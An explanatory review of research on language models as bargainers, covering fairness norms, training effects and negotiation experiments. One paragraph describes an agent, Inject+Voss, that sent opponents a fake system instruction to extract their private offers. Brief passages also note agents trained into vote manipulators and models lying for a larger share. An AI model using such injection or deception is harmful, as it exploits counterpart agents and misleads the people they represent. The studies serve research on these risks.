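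Some commenters worried that an agent could use its idea of fairness as a threat by offering to change it only if the other side gave something in return. Among later posts on threats, *Threat-Resistant Bargaining Megapost* (2022) introduced a bargaining solution called the ROSE value, and *How to Give in to Threats (without incentivizing them)* (2024) considered when an agent can safely give in to a threat.

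### Do language models hold different fairness norms?

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, found large differences between language models in the ultimatum game, even though these models learn from much of the same human writing. They asked six models how much they would offer and the smallest share they would accept, with stakes from $10 to $10,000, and repeated each version of the question 50 times. The model either played for itself or advised a human, and the opponent was either a human or another AI.

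| Model | Average offer | Average minimum accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

The models did not play each other, but the averages give a rough idea of what would happen if they did. In ten of the thirty ways to assign two different models to the two roles, the proposer's average offer is below the responder's average minimum, so the deal would fail. GPT-5 mini's offers would fail with all five other models. But every model's average offer is high enough for a copy of itself. This matches the experiments with learning agents, where agents that did well with their own kind failed with others.

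The averages combine different situations, though. When both players are AIs and the stake is $10, every model except GPT-5 mini offers about half or more, which would satisfy all six. At that stake, the larger Llama model offers another AI about 92 percent when playing for itself but suggests offering only about 20 percent when advising a human. Its offers depend too much on whom it represents to reflect a single fairness norm.

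Two copies of one model might fail to agree if the model applies a different standard in each role. When DeepSeek advised a human who was facing an AI, it suggested offering about 10 percent. In the AI's position, it required between 13 and 27 percent, depending on the stake. Araujo and Uhlig calculated that a human who followed this advice would get nothing if the responder had DeepSeek's own requirements.

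Generous offers may also have little to do with fairness. In their explanations, models often treated refusal as the main danger and recommended large offers as the safest way to get something. Mistral, for example, advised a human to keep $1 and give $9 to the other side. By the table's averages, Mistral would have accepted about $4.70 in that position, so much of the $9 was unnecessary. Araujo and Uhlig caution that a model's stated reasons do not reliably show how it arrived at an offer.

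These extremes may be partly due to the models' small size, since all but GPT-5 mini ran on a consumer notebook. *Is AI Becoming More Human?* (Gu, 2026) repeated the experiment with ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and two Gemini models. All five offered 30 to 47 percent on average, close to what humans offer. Gu thinks training models to be helpful and safe has pushed them towards human norms. If so, developers working separately may produce models with similar ideas of fairness, as happened with the LOLA agents on the grid. But all five required 11 to 26 percentage points more when acting for a human, so the standard still depended on the role.

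Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. In the ultimatum game, Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 percent, while OpenAI's newest models offered less. In another game, both players name a share at the same time and get nothing if the shares add up to more than 100 percent. When models played this game against each other, their average demands were mostly between 32 and 51 percent. Most pairs with such demands would reach a deal, but many would leave some of the surplus unclaimed. For example, two agents that each demand 41 percent, the highest average among Anthropic's models, leave 18 percent unclaimed.

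Sixteen of the models, mostly cheaper ones, played every game against each other. However, Affonso's chart of results for individual pairs covers the prisoner's dilemma, where there is no disagreement about which outcome counts as cooperation. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) ran a more direct test in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, pairing four Llama and Qwen models in a symmetric variant of the concert game. Player A prefers opera and player B prefers football. Each player gets 2 units if both choose its favourite, 1 if both choose the other's favourite, and nothing if they choose differently.

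When the models answered without reasoning first, eleven of the twelve pairings settled mostly or entirely on opera, regardless of which model played which role. Over 50 rounds, always choosing opera gives A 100 units and B 50, while taking turns would give each 75. The combined payoff is the same, so the pairs lost almost nothing in total by settling on an unequal outcome. Player B may not have accepted this outcome deliberately, because opera was also the first option in the prompt. An arbitrary convention, such as choosing the first option listed, can prevent a conflict as well as a shared norm can if both sides follow it.

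When two copies of the same model reasoned step by step before choosing, the convention weakened and player B began to press for football. Play moved further from equilibrium for three of the four models and closer to it for the fourth, Qwen 32B. A model whose reasoning accounts for what it is giving up may be harder to coordinate with than one that follows the order of the options, but four older models are too few to show that this holds generally.

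Copies of the same model can also fail in this way. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies of the same model played one-round games without communicating, knowing that their partner was a copy. They mostly did better than the equilibrium prediction when success meant choosing the same action. But when the two players preferred different outcomes, copies of open-weight models (models whose trained settings anyone can download) did worse than predicted, and larger models were not reliably better. Knowing that a partner reasons the same way doesn't help if each copy concludes that it should choose its own favourite, because the two will then mismatch every time.

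## Training language models to bargain

Language models learn in stages, and each stage could instill its own bargaining habits. Developers first train a model to predict human text, then often train it to imitate examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts a task many times, and each update makes its higher-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk have described how such training could produce a conflict-prone system. More recent experiments have trained and tested models in negotiations.

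### How training could build in a bad disposition

Imitating humans is the most direct way a model could learn to bargain badly. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a system that learns from a person who often retaliates even when retaliation brings no benefit. A system that wanted to retaliate would match this person's behaviour well, so training could favour that desire. Human negotiators also tend to overestimate how much one side's gain must come at the other's expense. A system that copied this error would miss trades in which each side gives up what it values less.

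A model trained on reasonable examples can still learn a bad disposition if it generalises poorly. Human vengefulness probably exists because the threat of revenge deters people from doing harm. But Macé and colleagues cite a 2019 review which found that people don't consciously consider deterrence when deciding how to take revenge, and sometimes choose forms of revenge that make no sense as deterrence. A system trained on human judgments could likewise learn to take revenge without regard to whether it deters anyone. Clifton adds that human preferences are especially hard to infer when several parties interact, because behaviour then also depends on what people believe about each other. Someone who rejects a deal may dislike the terms or distrust the person offering them, and a system that confuses the two could learn to reject good terms.

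Some dispositions survive training because training never triggers them. Suppose two agents learn to cooperate in a repeated game, and each would respond to a single betrayal by punishing the other forever. If neither betrays the other during training, the punishment never occurs, so training doesn't make it milder. It would appear only after deployment, when a partner betrayed the agent once, perhaps by mistake.

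Training with a narrow set of partners causes a similar problem, as happened when separately trained agents with different fairness norms met. An agent that practises only against its own latest version can do well against recent versions but badly against older ones. To avoid this, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, also had models practise against saved earlier versions of themselves. That adds variety, but all the partners still come from the same training run.

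### Rewarding relative standing

Scoring agents against each other can select for spite. Suppose two agents have 10 points each, and one of them can give up 1 point to make the other lose 3. An agent that cares only about its own score would not do this, because it would end up with 9 points instead of 10. But an agent that did it would finish 2 points ahead, because its rival would have only 7. If the developer keeps whichever agent has the higher score, it will keep the one that harmed its rival.

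If both agents do this, each ends up with 6 points. If one stopped, it would score 7, but its rival would score 9 and win. Selection on relative score can therefore maintain a habit that lowers each agent's score by 4 points.

The incentive to harm a rival weakens as the number of agents grows. If an agent's score is its own points minus the average of everyone else's, harming one rival among n agents changes that score by −1 + 3/(n − 1). The score rises by 2 points with two agents and by half a point with three, stays the same with four, and falls by about two-thirds of a point with ten.

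Having many entrants does not always remove the problem, however. Caspar Oesterheld points out in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* that if only two entrants have a realistic chance of first place, each gains from the other's losses whenever they meet. Oesterheld guesses that the effect is small in simple prisoner's dilemma tournaments, which offer few ways to hurt an opponent without losing much oneself, but that more complex games would offer many.

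Clifton compares this with evolution, where selection can also favour success relative to others. Clifton cites research on the evolution of spite, starting with a 1970 paper by the biologist W. D. Hamilton, and a 2007 study of aggression towards outsiders by Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles. One hypothesis is that hostility to outsiders evolved because groups competed for something only one of them could have. Macé and colleagues suggest that AI training could create a similar pressure if it placed agents in groups and selected them by how their group performed relative to other groups.

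Spite can also raise an agent's score when that score depends only on its own results. If rivals know that an agent will accept losses to hurt them, they have a reason to give way, as they do with a stubborn bargainer.

Some methods that use relative scores do not reward spite. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models, compares several attempts by the same model at the same task, so harming an opponent in one attempt does not lower the scores of the other attempts. In the two-agent example, the harmful attempt would score 1 point below the rest, and training would discourage it. The risk of rewarding spite is greater when developers choose agents by their place in a ranking or train them on many games that one side can win only if the other loses.

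Oesterheld proposes splitting a tournament's entrants into two groups. Each agent plays only members of the other group and competes for rank only within its own, so it gains nothing from an opponent's losses. However, each agent then meets about half as many opponents, which makes its score a less reliable measure of its ability. Macé and colleagues similarly recommend selecting agents by their absolute performance, but they are unsure whether developers could reliably shape the preferences of a system whose training had otherwise gone wrong.

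### Tough openings and warm manners

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran a tournament at Yale in which five leading models of 2025 bargained over consumer goods. The model that made the toughest opening offers won the most surplus and closed the most deals. Each side had a hidden reservation price, the most a buyer would pay or the least a seller would accept. Every model played both roles against every other model and a copy of itself. Each buyer-seller pairing covered the same 600 products, for 15,000 negotiations in total. A worthwhile deal existed for 400 of the products. For the other 200, the seller's minimum was higher than the buyer's maximum, so the right result was no deal.

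The seller named a price first, and the two sides then had up to ten rounds to exchange offers and messages. The instructions advised both sides to open aggressively, concede gradually and walk away when appropriate, so the tournament measured how well the models carried out a strategy more than which strategy they would have chosen. The table gives their average results where a worthwhile deal was possible. The surplus figures cover only negotiations that ended in a deal.

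| Model | Buyer's share of surplus | Deals as buyer | Seller's share of surplus | Deals as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 98% | 77% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 94% | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 94% | 58% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 86% | 58% | 95% |

As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at 3.04 times its minimum price on average, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then gave up 55 percent of its remaining margin each round, more than any other seller. If its minimum was $100 and it followed these averages exactly, its price would fall from $304 to $192, $141 and $119. With the same minimum, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave up 43 percent per round, would go from about $210 to $163, $136 and $120. Their prices would be almost the same after three concessions, so o3 would get much more from a buyer who accepted early and could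 still reach a deal with one who held out.

Bergemann and colleagues describe this as price discrimination, or basing each buyer's price on what that buyer will accept. As the seller, o3 took 88 percent of the surplus from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 68 percent from a copy of itself. Flash conceded fastest of the five buyers and ended its negotiations soonest, so it got the smallest share and the fewest deals.

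Two models that both opened with tough offers did not usually deadlock. As a buyer, o3 closed 98 percent of worthwhile deals on average across five opponents, so it must have closed at least about 90 percent with a copy of itself, even if it closed every deal with the other four. But models did seem to lose deals when they were tough and conceded too little, since Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded slowest of the sellers and closed the fewest deals. The five models differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot show how much of the result came from the opening price.

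Some models also accepted losing deals under pressure from o3. When o3 was the buyer and no worthwhile deal existed, GPT-4.1 sold below its own minimum 11.5 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.5 percent, while o3 never did so when selling to a copy of itself. Bergemann and colleagues attribute such individually irrational deals to training that rewards models for being fluent and agreeable. Training can therefore make an agent too willing to concede as well as too aggressive.

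Friendly agents did well in an even larger competition at MIT, which seems at first to contradict the Yale result. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, had 278 people from more than 40 countries write instructions for AI negotiators. The agents then held 180,098 negotiations, including some over a rental contract, a job contract and the price of a chair. GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and understanding) and for dominance (firmness in pursuing one's own interests).

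Across all negotiations, warmer agents earned more because they reached more deals. In the rental and job talks, however, they earned less than colder agents when they reached a deal. Dominant agents got better terms in the deals they made but reached an impasse more often. In the transcripts, warm agents asked more questions and expressed more gratitude, both of which were associated with reaching a deal. Dominant agents tended to have longer conversations, which were associated with impasses.

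An agent can be both warm and dominant. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes Therapist 2.0, which was told to build rapport first and then use what it learned to gain as much as possible. It did well at reaching deals and claiming value. Another agent, The Art of the Deal, was told to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Its opponents often walked away, so it struggled to gain much. These findings are consistent with the Yale result, in which o3 made high demands but conceded enough to close most deals.

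An ideal bargainer would walk away from a rude opponent only if the rudeness suggested that the opponent wouldn't offer good terms. The agents that left may have made this inference, or they may have picked up a human dislike of bullying. The competition's results don't show which explanation is right, and its agents differed in their instructions, not their training. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, cautions in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may stay however badly the other behaves.

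Inject+Voss, one of the agents best at claiming value, exploited a different weakness. It sent opponents a message that looked like a system instruction, asking them to list their offers from opening to final and promising that Inject+Voss would not see the answers. Opponents that complied gave away private information that an ideal bargainer would protect. Training a model to follow instructions can therefore make it a weaker negotiator. The tactic also left opponents dissatisfied, which hurt the agent's final rank because the competition counted opponents' satisfaction as well as value claimed.

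### What imitation and reinforcement learning changed

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts). The models first learned to imitate transcripts of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, negotiating with itself. They then practised against GPT-4.1 using reinforcement learning, with eight attempts at each negotiation. The researchers tested the models at every stage against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which the models had not trained against.

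The models learned to hold out for better terms through imitation, and reinforcement learning largely reversed this. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result against GPT-4.1 first and against o3-mini second.

| Measure | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer's share of surplus | 22.4% / 11.2% | 40.8% / 36.1% | 20.4% / 11.6% |
| 14B seller's deal rate | 97.3% / 94.5% | 49.3% / 41.0% | 99.0% / 95.5% |
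| 8B seller's deals when no worthwhile deal existed | 4.0% / 4.0% | 0.5% / 0.25% | 4.0% / 6.5% |

Imitation raised the surplus share in every role and roughly doubled it in most cases. It lowered the deal rate in most cases, though the initially weak 8B buyer closed more deals. The gains carried over to bargaining against o3-mini, which suggests that the models learned a general way of bargaining. On the cheapest goods, the 8B buyer's share against o3-mini rose from 1.8 to 31.5 percent.

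Bergemann and colleagues trace the reversal to the reward. It combined four parts, each between 0 and 1:

R = 0.5 × valid format + 0.5 × successful execution + 0.5 × consistency + surplus share.

The consistency part penalised an agent for accepting or proposing terms worse than ones already rejected. The surplus part was zero whether the agent walked away or accepted a deal at a loss. A seller with a minimum of $100 would score the same on this part whether it accepted $80 or refused. About 35 percent of the sampled negotiations had no worthwhile deal, and accepting a bad one carried no direct penalty. In the rest, any profitable deal scored more than walking away. An agent could therefore raise its score by becoming more willing to accept deals in general, without learning when to refuse.

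Whether the reversal hurt the agent depends on its role. Multiplying the deal rate by the surplus share gives the fraction of all available surplus that an agent captured. Against GPT-4.1, the 14B seller captured about 38 percent before training. After imitation it captured at most about 34 percent, because it held out too firmly and lost more from failed deals than it gained from better terms. Reinforcement learning corrected this and raised the figure to about 40 percent.

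The 8B buyer, by contrast, captured about 12 percent of the available surplus before training and 28 percent after imitation, but after reinforcement learning it could have captured no more than 20.4 percent even if it had closed every deal. The surplus part of the reward would have favoured the earlier behaviour, so a bias towards closing deals does not fully explain the decline. The other parts of the reward, worth up to 1.5 points together, may have contributed, because an agent that accepted early had fewer chances to lose those points through a faulty message or an inconsistent offer.

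Accepting losing deals hurt only the smaller model. The 14B seller almost never accepted one at any stage, but two model sizes are too few to show that larger models are generally safer. Bergemann and colleagues call the experiment a pilot study and recommend penalising deals made at a loss and training against more varied opponents.

### Whether reinforcement learning makes models greedy

A different reward produced a much tougher negotiator. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a buyer against a fixed copy of the same model as the seller. The buyer's reward for a deal was (B − P)/|B − C|, where B is its budget, P the price and C the seller's cost. With a budget of $50 and a cost of $30, a price of $35 would score 15/20 = 0.75. Walking away scored zero, and proposing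 a price above the budget ended the talks with a score of −1.

Before training, the buyer opened close to its budget. Within about 12 rounds of training updates, it learned to open very low. Between rounds 12 and 20, its demands were so aggressive that many talks ended without a deal, which scored zero. It then learned to make concessions and persuade the seller, and eventually captured more surplus than models over ten times its size. A developer who had stopped training between rounds 12 and 20 would have ended up with a stubborn agent that often failed to reach a deal.

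The trained buyer also did well against stronger and more hostile sellers it had not met in training. But the seller it practised against never learned to resist its tactics. If both agents were learning, they might take longer to get past the impasse stage, since each would keep adjusting to the other.

Piche and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to train several open-weight language models in repeated games where both sides were learning. The three games all had the same temptation as the prisoner's dilemma. One was the prisoner's dilemma itself, with its name and usual labels removed so that the models could not simply recall advice about it. The models started with cooperative habits but moved towards greedy play in all three games.

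In another of the games, greed can waste 45 percent of the points available. Two players divide items that may be worth 10 points each to one player and 1 point each to the other. Suppose there are ten items and the players swap values every round. If both always demand everything, the rules give each player five items, worth 50 points in one round and 5 in the next, an average of 27.5. If the player who values the items less always gives them up, each player gets 100 points every other round, an average of 50.

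In a single round, the player with the lower value gains 5 points by demanding everything, and the other player loses 50. An ideal bargainer that cared only about its own score would make this demand if the players never met again. If they meet again, each can make cooperation worthwhile for the other by punishing greed, but ordinary training failed to find this solution. Indifference to the other player's losses was enough to produce this failure, without any spite.

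Greedy trained agents could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, because it cooperated too readily. To bargain well in these games, an agent has to cooperate with partners that also cooperate, and stop when those partners don't.

Piche and colleagues got closer to this with a method called Advantage Alignment, which has the same aim as the LOLA algorithm but needs less computing power. Ordinary training weights each action by its advantage, which is how much better the agent did than expected. For agent 1 at time t, Advantage Alignment replaces its own advantage A1(t) with

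A1(t) + βγ × A2(t) × Σ γ^(t−k) A1(k),

where A2(t) is the other agent's advantage and the sum runs over all earlier times k. The factor γ, which is no greater than 1, gives less weight to events further back, and β sets the strength of the added term. If agent 1 has done well recently, the sum is positive, and training favours actions that also help agent 2. If agent 1 has done badly, the sum is negative, and training favours actions that hurt agent 2. The agent thus learns to reward good treatment and punish greed.

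Agents trained this way earned more together than ordinarily trained agents, and a greedy agent failed to exploit one of them when it trained against the finished agent. The method needs both agents' rewards during training, but a developer can supply these by training a model against copies of itself. Two such agents from different developers could still clash when several outcomes are fair, as agents from separate LOLA runs did in the concert game.

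The effect of reinforcement learning thus depends heavily on what the reward measures. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) found the same in games such as Avalon, where some players secretly work against the others. Trained agents became good at inferring hidden roles and predicting other players' decisions. They also learned to sway votes when the reward explicitly counted their influence on other players. A developer that rewarded only an agent's own gains could unintentionally produce a skilled manipulator if influencing others were the easiest way to raise the score.

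## Language models' deals measured against the calculated best

Deal rates and shares of the surplus show which models bargain better than others, but measuring how far they all fall short of an ideal bargainer requires a setting in which researchers can calculate the best possible result. Several studies from 2026 used such settings, and their findings seem to conflict. In two of them, language models almost always reached a deal, but they captured nearly all the available value in one study and wasted a fifth of it in the other.

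### One contract and one secret

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over a supply contract. The seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and the buyer resells it at 60. They must agree on a quantity and a total payment within ten rounds, or both get nothing. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. The seller considers the two equally likely. Liang and Xu tested nine models: a flagship, a mid-tier and an older baseline model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

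The order quantity determines the total surplus, and the payment divides it between the two sides. At these prices, the best order equals average demand, because an unsold unit costs as much as a missed sale. Ordering that amount creates an expected surplus of about 2,160 when demand is high and 960 when it is low. If the two sides compromised on 60 units, they would lose about 17 percent of that surplus when demand is high and 38 percent when it is low.

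A buyer with high demand has a reason to hide it, since the seller would ask for more if it knew. Liang and Xu therefore used perfect Bayesian equilibrium as their benchmark, in which each side always makes its best move given its beliefs and revises those beliefs correctly after every offer. If the buyer goes first, a low-demand buyer proposes terms that a high-demand buyer would not want to copy. The offer reveals the buyer's demand, and the seller accepts at once. If the seller goes first, it proposes terms that only a high-demand buyer would accept. A low-demand buyer refuses and makes a counteroffer, which the seller accepts. Ideal bargainers would settle in 1.25 rounds on average and lose almost none of the surplus.

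In the main experiment, each model negotiated 240 times with a copy of itself. Overall, the models agreed in 98.9 percent of the talks and captured 95.4 percent of the surplus before any loss from delay, but they took an average of 2.98 rounds.

| Bargainers | Talks ending in a deal | Surplus captured, before delay | Rounds | Individually irrational deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 100.0% | 98.9% | 3.25 | 0.0% |
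| Mid-tier models | 99.9% | 96.4% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
| Baseline models | 96.8% | 91.0% | 2.75 | 19.2% |
| Ideal bargainers | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.25 | 0.0% |

Failed talks account for only about a quarter of the missing surplus. Nearly two-thirds comes from deals that were acceptable to both sides but set the wrong quantity.

The individually irrational deals came mostly from two older models that do not reason step by step before answering. GPT-4o-mini made such deals in 36.2 percent of its talks and Qwen2.5-14B in 20 percent, even though they were instructed to reject any contract with a negative expected profit. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only baseline model that does reason first, made them in 2.9 percent. In most cases the buyer had overestimated its revenue, which is harder to calculate than whether a payment covers the seller's costs. The flaw therefore looks more like bad arithmetic than a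 bargaining disposition, and the stronger models were largely free of it.

### How much delay costs

Flagship models took the most rounds, but whether this made them worse bargainers depends on how much profit a side loses with each round. According to the prompts, each round of delay would multiply a side's profit by a factor between 0.4 and 0.9, like δ in Rubinstein's model. A deal in the third round keeps 81 percent of its value if the factor is 0.9, but only 16 percent if it is 0.4.

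With this discounting, the models captured 66.2 percent of the surplus, compared with 96.4 percent for ideal bargainers. They lost between 21 and 34 percent to delay alone, depending on the discount factors. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, was the slowest model at 3.75 rounds. Its result fell from 98.7 percent before discounting to 50.8 percent after, lower than any baseline model's.

A round between language models takes only seconds, however, so delay may cost a real company almost nothing. Liang and Xu therefore treat the discounted figures as a stress test. When they removed discounting from the prompt, the models took 4.02 rounds instead of 3.39 and captured about the same share of the surplus.

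The models finished sooner when delay cost more, but not soon enough. Even when each round cost the buyer 60 percent of its profit, talks lasted 2.63 rounds on average. That is a mistake by the game's standards, whatever the discounting would mean outside the game. One cause was that sellers who went first proposed about 60 units on average, halfway between the two likely levels of demand, so the parties then had to correct the quantity through counteroffers.

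### When providers' habits meet

Models from different providers divided the surplus very differently. When both sides were copies of the same model, the buyer got about 40 percent with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. All nine models also tended to split the surplus more evenly than ideal bargainers would. When waiting cost the buyer much more than the seller, ideal bargainers would have left the buyer about 13 percent, but the models left the buyer 40 percent. In the reverse case, buyers got 71 percent instead of 91. The models may have picked up a fairness norm from human writing, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

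These differences did not cause breakdowns when Liang and Xu paired the three providers' flagships. All 1,440 negotiations ended in a deal, and each combination of providers captured at least 95 percent of the surplus before delay. By contrast, learning agents with different fairness norms often failed to cooperate when researchers paired them.

The differences instead affected who gained. Gemini 3 Pro, which often claimed more than 80 percent of the surplus in its first offer, got 67 percent as a buyer and 48 percent as a seller. GPT-5.2 got 55 and 43 percent. Qwen3-Max got only 27 percent as a seller. As a buyer, it had gotten 91 percent against a copy of itself but got only about 60 percent against the other two models, so its earlier success was largely due to a weak opponent.

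The contract may have made agreement easier than in the concert game, where the players had only two ways to coordinate. A payment can take any value, so a softer bargainer can concede a little at a time.

### Several issues at once

Splitting the difference is a safe way to settle a price, because every price in the zone of possible agreement is Pareto-efficient. But it can waste value when the parties are negotiating several issues. Suppose a job candidate values getting their way on salary at 40 points and on the start date at 15, while the employer values salary at 15 and the start date at 40. If they meet halfway on both, each gets 27.5 points. If the candidate decides the salary and the employer decides the start date, each gets 40.

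*Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models find such trades. Agents from two model families held 160 negotiations over job offers and supplier contracts. Each negotiation covered five issues with five possible settings each, and each side had a private table showing how many points every setting was worth, so the researchers could calculate the value of all 3,125 possible packages.

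The agents agreed in 96.2 percent of the negotiations, but only one of the 154 deals (0.7 percent) was Pareto-efficient. That test is strict, since a deal fails it if even a small change would help one side without hurting the other. The amount of value lost is more informative. The average deal gave up 20.5 percent of the joint value available, while a package picked at random from those acceptable to both sides would have given up 24.1 percent. About six turns of negotiation therefore gained the agents only 3.6 percentage points.

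Both sides wanted the same outcome on one of the five issues, yet 76.6 percent of deals did not include it. Human negotiators often make this mistake too. Deception was not the main reason, because the agents lost almost as much value when they were instructed to be honest about their priorities.

The agents often misjudged the other side's priorities, identifying the top one 51 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. Li and colleagues then gave a model the same transcripts each time and changed only the model's own point table. It identified a negotiator's top priority 67 percent of the time when its own priorities matched the negotiator's, and 52 percent when they were reversed. It seemed to fill gaps in the evidence by assuming that others shared its priorities. The researchers tested only one model this way, so others might do better.

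Better information about the other side may not be enough to fix the problem. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce had copies of a large Qwen3 model negotiate a car sale with ten terms, including price, colour and warranty. Some agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. The researchers scored each side from 0, for a deal no better than walking away, to 1, for its ideal deal.

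With no lists, buyers scored 0.65 on average and sellers 0.45. When only the seller had a list, the buyer's score rose to 0.72 and the seller's fell to 0.40, although an ideal seller could have ignored a list that didn't help. The share of talks that ended without a deal also rose, from 13 to 22 percent.

The agents' written reasoning showed that they understood the lists. But sellers tended to use them to decide what to give the buyer, without asking for something valuable in return. The final price closely followed the first price anyone named and had little to do with how much either side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues then required agents to write down a concession and a matching demand before each offer. This did not make the deals more efficient, and among agents with lists, the share of talks that failed rose from 13 to 20 percent.

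### Why the results differ

The supply contract was an easier problem than the five-issue deals. Only the quantity affected the total surplus, the prompts gave both agents the profit formulas and the probabilities, and the one hidden fact had two possible values. In the five-issue deals, Li and colleagues' agents had to discover a table of preferences through conversation.

Model quality probably matters too, but Li and colleagues do not name the models they used. Strong models can still miss the best deals. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) covers 160 negotiation tasks in which agreement was easy to reach. Claude came within about 5 percent of the efficient limit in 21.2 percent of them and GPT-5.4 in 14.5 percent. Only about 8 percent of each model's results were both that close to the limit and reasonably even.

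Uncertainty about the future makes bargaining even harder. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) had models negotiate catering supply contracts and then carry them out week by week. The models wrote efficient contracts when prices and deliveries were predictable. In one highly unpredictable setting, only three of nine pairings wrote a contract that benefited both sides, and a simple rule-based negotiator did better. Unless prompted to, the models also rarely specified what should happen if something went wrong.

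### Humans and calculating agents

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), Qian, Zhu and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities compared language models with humans and with agents that calculate their best move. Groups of three traded coloured chips, and each player started with ten of each colour. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player had private values between $0.10 and $1.00 for the other colours. If one player values blue chips at $0.20 and another at $0.90, each blue chip that moves from the first player to the second creates $0.70 for them to share.

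The 216 human participants played only with other humans, and the artificial agents played from the same starting positions with others of their own kind. The calculating agents, called Bayesian agents, estimated how likely each combination of the others' values was and updated these estimates after each response. They proposed whichever trade had the highest expected gain for themselves, assuming that others would accept any profitable trade.

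Bayesian agents captured 74 to 80 percent of the largest possible joint gain, depending on the number of colours. Humans and GPT-4o captured 54 to 69 percent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro 42 to 45 percent. Players could not realistically reach 100 percent, because they had private information and only nine proposals per game.

Other players often refused the Bayesian agents' proposals, which typically asked for more chips than they offered. But a refused agent lost only a turn, and the refusal gave everyone new information about the players' values, so frequent refusals can be part of good bargaining. The language models, by contrast, often offered more chips than they requested, sometimes as many as five for one, and some of their proposals would have left them worse off. Other models usually accepted, but the early trades used up chips that the players later needed for better trades.

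Humans mostly proposed swapping equal numbers of chips, even though the chips had different values to different players. This fairness norm leaves out much of what determines a deal's value, but it did about as well as GPT-4o's generous offers.

The Bayesian agents could make deals easily because their partners were also Bayesian agents, which accept any trade that benefits them. Humans who expected an even swap might have kept refusing their offers, but the experiment never mixed the groups. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so their results may be weak evidence about newer models.

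### What greater capability buys

More capable agents can increase the total surplus from a deal, or one side can gain a larger share of it. The deal gets closer to efficient only if the total surplus grows.

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, found large differences in the total surplus captured. They used negotiation exercises from a business school. In one, a job offer with several terms, 23 pairs of MBA students captured an average of 87.4 percent of the possible surplus. The table shows how well some of the models did when negotiating with copies of themselves. The planning aid prompted a model to track what the other side wanted and to set goals for each round.

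| Model | Surplus captured alone | Surplus captured with planning aid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Grok-3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

The weaker models gained the most from the aid, so part of their shortfall came from not keeping track of the negotiation. The Salesforce template may have failed because it covered only one exchange at a time, while this aid carried a plan from round to round.

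GPT-5 also negotiated directly with students, and took 60 percent of the surplus when price was the only issue. In a job negotiation with seven issues, students who had just been coached for such cases got 54 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant. When models negotiated with each other, those that lied more than their opponents tended to get a larger share. This can be consistent with ideal bargaining, which does not require honesty.

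Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how much a better model helps when agents trade real goods. For a week, Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market, and in two of them each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

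For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Employees did not seem to notice the disadvantage, and rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on its prices once Anthropic accounted for the seller's asking price.

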